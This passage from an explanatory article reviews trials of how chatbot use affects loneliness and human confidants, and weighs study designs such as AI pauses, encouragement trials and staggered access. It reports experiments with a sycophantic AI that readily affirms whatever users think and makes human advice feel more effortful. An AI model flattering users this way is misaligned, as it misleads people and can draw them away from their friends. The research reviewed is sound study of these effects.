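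Participants socialised slightly less by the end of the four weeks. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the time of year could explain this, since the study had no comparison group that didn't use AI. Participants who talked to ChatGPT for longer also ended up socialising less than others who had started at the same level. The difference was about 0.05 points for each standard deviation of daily use, equivalent to three people in ten moving down one band on one of the six questions. Participants chose how long to talk, so some may have talked more because they were lonely that month.

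The trial assigned topics at random, so the comparison between topics is more trustworthy. Shi and colleagues report that among people assigned personal topics, preference for talking to a human about personal issues fell by 10.3 percent and preference for AI rose by 11.6 percent. Among those who chose their own topics, preference for a human fell by 5.4 percent and preference for AI rose by 9.5 percent. The trial was too short to show whether these people then confided less in their friends.

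*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) did include people without a chatbot. For three weeks, one group talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day and the other played word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. In the first two weeks, the chatbot group reported a stronger desire to connect socially, the opposite of what the displacement hypothesis predicts. But people who want more company don't necessarily have more of it, and three weeks of assigned chats with a new companion may differ greatly from a habit that someone has chosen and kept up for years.

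### Trials of an AI that always agrees

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, looked for an earlier step in the process. In one experiment, 592 people described a personal situation and named someone they would normally ask for advice. They then discussed the situation with either a neutral AI or a sycophantic one, which readily affirms whatever the user thinks. Afterwards, those who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected that getting the person they had named to understand them would take more effort, and were more likely to feel they had already talked about the situation enough.

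The second result is close to substitution, since a person who feels they have talked enough has less reason to call a friend. However, the effects were small, though somewhat larger when the confidant was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner. On the question of effort, the average person in the sycophantic group scored higher than about 57 percent of the neutral group, where 50 percent would mean no effect. Nobody checked whether participants went on to have the conversation.

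In a longer experiment with 1,364 people, participants in the AI groups had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal dilemmas. Compared with participants who used the neutral AI, those who used the sycophantic AI became more inclined to ask it for advice relative to friends and family. They were also a little less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues chose dilemmas in which agreement could do harm, such as whether to end a friendship or refuse to help someone, so ordinary use might have weaker effects.

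These comparisons show the effect of making an AI more agreeable, not the effect of having AI at all. The experiment had a group without AI, but its members completed only the surveys before and after. The experiment also didn't count confidants. If people gradually withdraw from their friends because talking to them takes more effort than talking to an AI, three weeks may be long enough to see their attitudes change but too short to see them lose anyone.

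### A trial that took AI away

The strongest evidence that AI reduces human contact comes from people who gave up AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites. The one-day group was a good comparison because everyone in both groups knew they were in a study about giving up AI.

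Over the two weeks, the group with the longer pause interacted with more people in person and became less lonely than the other group. The gap in daily contacts grew as the pause went on. Time spent socializing also rose more on average, but this difference could have been due to chance. The effects were small, between about 0.10 and 0.18 standard deviations.

This is striking because few participants were using ChatGPT as a confidant. About 84 percent used it most for productivity, and only 3.2 percent of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. In 7.7 percent of written answers, people in the longer pause described asking others for things they would normally have asked AI for, such as recipes from relatives. This is substitution, and it supports the suspicion that AI can replace the small requests through which people keep in touch, even if no one confides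 in it.

But the trial measured contact, not confidants. It also found a gain of 0.10 standard deviations on the Lubben scale. If scores varied as much as in the trial by Fang and colleagues, that gain is equivalent to a little over half of the participants moving up one band on one of the scale's six questions. Few people find a new confidant in two weeks, so most of the gain probably comes from people feeling closer to those they already knew, or remembering them more readily after seeing them.

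Uneven dropout is a more serious problem. In the group with the longer pause, 86 percent completed the final survey, compared with 74 percent of the other group, perhaps because people in the longer-pause group could earn $80 for complying and the others only $5.71. To match the other group's completion rate, the longer-pause group would have to lose about one in seven of its finishers. If those were its most sociable members, its average would drop by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, which is more than the effect itself. This is the worst case, and Zhao and colleagues' estimates changed little when they reweighted for dropout, but reweighting can't correct for reasons for dropping out that they didn't measure.

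The pause didn't reduce loneliness more for people who spent more minutes a day with AI than for lighter users, which is also some evidence against the idea that AI simply uses up time. People with older accounts did benefit more. Long use may have changed whom they ask for help, or people who adopted ChatGPT early may be different.

Two weeks after the pause, the longer-pause group was still less lonely, though only 442 people answered that survey. It is still unknown whether such a pause would restore a lost friendship, or whether AI had caused these people to lose any friends. None of these trials used a name generator, and the important matters question would have been of little use in them because it covers six months.

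### Interviewing the same people for longer

A panel study lasting a year or more can use the "important matters" question properly. But comparing new AI users with everyone else assumes that both groups would have gained or lost confidants at the same rate without AI.

That assumption is likely to fail because people often turn to AI when their lives change. Suppose people who move to a new city lose one confidant on average, and 40 percent of new users moved during the year, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. Moving would then lead new users to lose an average of 0.4 confidants and everyone else 0.1. The panel would show a displacement of 0.3 confidants per new user even if AI use had no effect.

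A study can also miss a real loss caused by AI. If people tend to start using AI when they have fewer confidants than usual, many will gain confidants over the next year, as they would have without AI, and those gains can hide the loss.

At least three rounds are necessary to see whether confidants disappeared before or after AI use began. If rounds are a year apart, a break-up in March and a first AI chat in April would look simultaneous, so the team should ask for the month of each. It should also ask what happened to each person named in an earlier round but not in the current one. Of the answers "We fell out", "she moved away" and "I don't need to ask him any more", only the last suggests that AI played a part. Respondents may not know the true reason for a loss, but the team can easily set aside losses that they attribute to a death.

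### Encouraging people to use or pause AI

Researchers can't force people to confide in a chatbot for a year, but they can randomly encourage some of them to. In this invented example, a team recruits 4,000 adults and offers a random half a free subscription to an AI advisor, with weekly reminders. After a year, the results are as follows:

| | Encouraged | Not encouraged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
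| Use an AI advisor every week | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Average confidants named | 2.46 | 2.50 | −0.04 |

Comparing users with non-users would bring back the selection problem, so the team compares everyone it encouraged with everyone it didn't. Only 20 percent of people changed their AI use because of the offer. If the offer affected confidants only by changing AI use, those people must account for the whole difference of 0.04. The effect on each of them is therefore

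−0.04 / 0.20 = −0.20 confidants.

About one in five of the people who became weekly users because of the offer lost a confidant, assuming nobody lost more than one and nobody gained any.

The calculation assumes that the offer affects the number of confidants only by getting people to use AI. If the reminders also mentioned loneliness, and this led people to see more of their friends, the average might rise by 0.02 confidants. In that case, AI's own effect on the average would be −0.06, and the true effect on each new user −0.30. Dividing by 0.20 makes any such error five times as large. The method also assumes that the offer discourages nobody from using AI, and it estimates the effect only for people whom the offer persuaded. The trial doesn't measure AI's effect on the 40 percent who would have used it anyway, who include most of the people who already confide in it every night.

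Weak encouragement also makes the result imprecise. With a standard deviation of 1.8 confidants, the difference of −0.04 has a 95 percent interval of about −0.15 to 0.07. Dividing by 0.20 gives an interval for the effect on each new user, from a loss of 0.76 confidants to a gain of 0.36. The trial would need about 31,800 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of −0.20. If the encouragement changed the behaviour of 80 percent of people rather than 20 percent, about 2,000 in each group would be enough.

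That is a good argument for paying people to stop using AI. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 81 percent of those who finished the two-week pause complied fully. A longer pause would be expensive, though. At the same $40 a week, paying 2,000 people to go six months without AI would cost about $2.1 million, and many would probably give up before the end.

A pause also leaves out some of the people who matter most. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to go without AI for $40 a week, and those who depend on it heavily might refuse. It would also be reckless to pay people with suicidal thoughts to give up AI if they have no other support. Finally, a friendship that lapsed over two years may not resume when someone stops using a chatbot, so a pause could show no effect on confidants even where AI had displaced several.

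### Staggered access

Sometimes an organisation introduces an AI advisor in stages. A university might offer one to some halls of residence in September and to the rest a year later. If it chooses the order at random, researchers can compare students in the first halls with those still waiting. Otherwise, they have to assume that friendships in the two sets of halls would have developed in the same way without the advisor. A university that starts with the halls where students seem loneliest would break that assumption.

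The main advantage of assigning whole halls rather than individuals is that it keeps more friends in the same group, since friends often live in the same hall. If students were assigned individually, a student who lost a confidant to a chatbot could be in the comparison group. That group's average would then fall too, and the measured effect would be too small. Assigning whole halls keeps more of these losses in the treatment group, but it makes the estimate less precise, because 2,000 students in 20 halls provide much less information than 2,000 separately assigned students.

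Students waiting for the advisor can already use ChatGPT, so a staggered introduction would compare two AI advisors, or more AI use with slightly less. This design works best for people who would otherwise have little access to AI, or for a new feature that isn't available elsewhere. The team has to measure everyone's use of every AI system.

When the second set of halls gets access, researchers should compare its students only with people who don't yet have access, not with students in the first set. If AI causes people to lose confidants gradually, students in the first halls will still be losing them, which will make the loss in the second halls look smaller than it is.

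### Outages, retired models and age limits

An outage cuts millions of people off from an AI advisor at once, for reasons unrelated to their friendships. If a panel is already keeping daily diaries, researchers can check whether users of that system talk to more people than usual that day, compared with users of other systems. They have to assume that nothing else affected the two groups differently. Since most outages last hours and affect only one system, the results will understate what people would do without AI for a month. An outage can help check the diversion share, but it is far too short to change anyone's network size.

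Retiring a model has a more lasting effect. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed access to GPT-4o, which upset many users, as Wang-Sun and colleagues recount. Researchers could have compared how contact with other people changed among those attached to GPT-4o and among users of other chatbots, assuming that it would otherwise have changed equally in both groups. But anyone who lost GPT-4o could talk to GPT-5 immediately, so the comparison would show the effect of losing a particular AI, not of losing AI advisors. Users might also call a friend because they are upset about the change, and researchers could mistake that extra call for a conversation that AI had been displacing.

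Age limits last longer still. If a company bars under-18s from its companion chatbots, researchers can compare people just below the limit with people just above it. This comparison assumes that nothing else relevant changes at 18, but in many countries people leave school and home at about that age, and lose or replace many of their confidants. Researchers could remove much of this problem by making the same comparison in data from before the rule began. Teenagers can also give a false age or switch to a general chatbot, so if a study finds no change in confidants, the reason may be that the rule didn't reduce AI use.

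### How to read the results

Because no single design covers everything, the best plan would combine a panel lasting several years with a trial in which some members are randomly assigned to pause AI use or to be offered it. On present evidence, the results of the pause trial fit either of the first two rows below, because both rows begin with fewer human conversations and the trial ended too soon to distinguish between them.

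| Pattern of results | Most likely reading | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People randomly assigned to more AI use soon have fewer conversations with others. A year or more later they name fewer confidants or get less support, whichever question order they received. | Displacement | Some of the lost ties may have given little support. |
| They have fewer conversations about the problems they take to AI, but the same confidants and support a year or more later. | Substitution without lasting loss | Losses may take longer than the study lasted. |
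| They have as many conversations as before, or more, and at least as many confidants and as much support. | Addition to human support | The average may hide losses among a minority. |
| Users have fewer confidants than non-users, but already did before they started, and random changes in AI use make no difference. | Selection | The study may be too small to detect a real effect as well. |
| The gap appears only when questions about AI come first, only in one survey mode or with certain interviewers, or disappears when researchers re-interview people who named nobody. | Artefact | A real effect may remain once the fault is corrected. |
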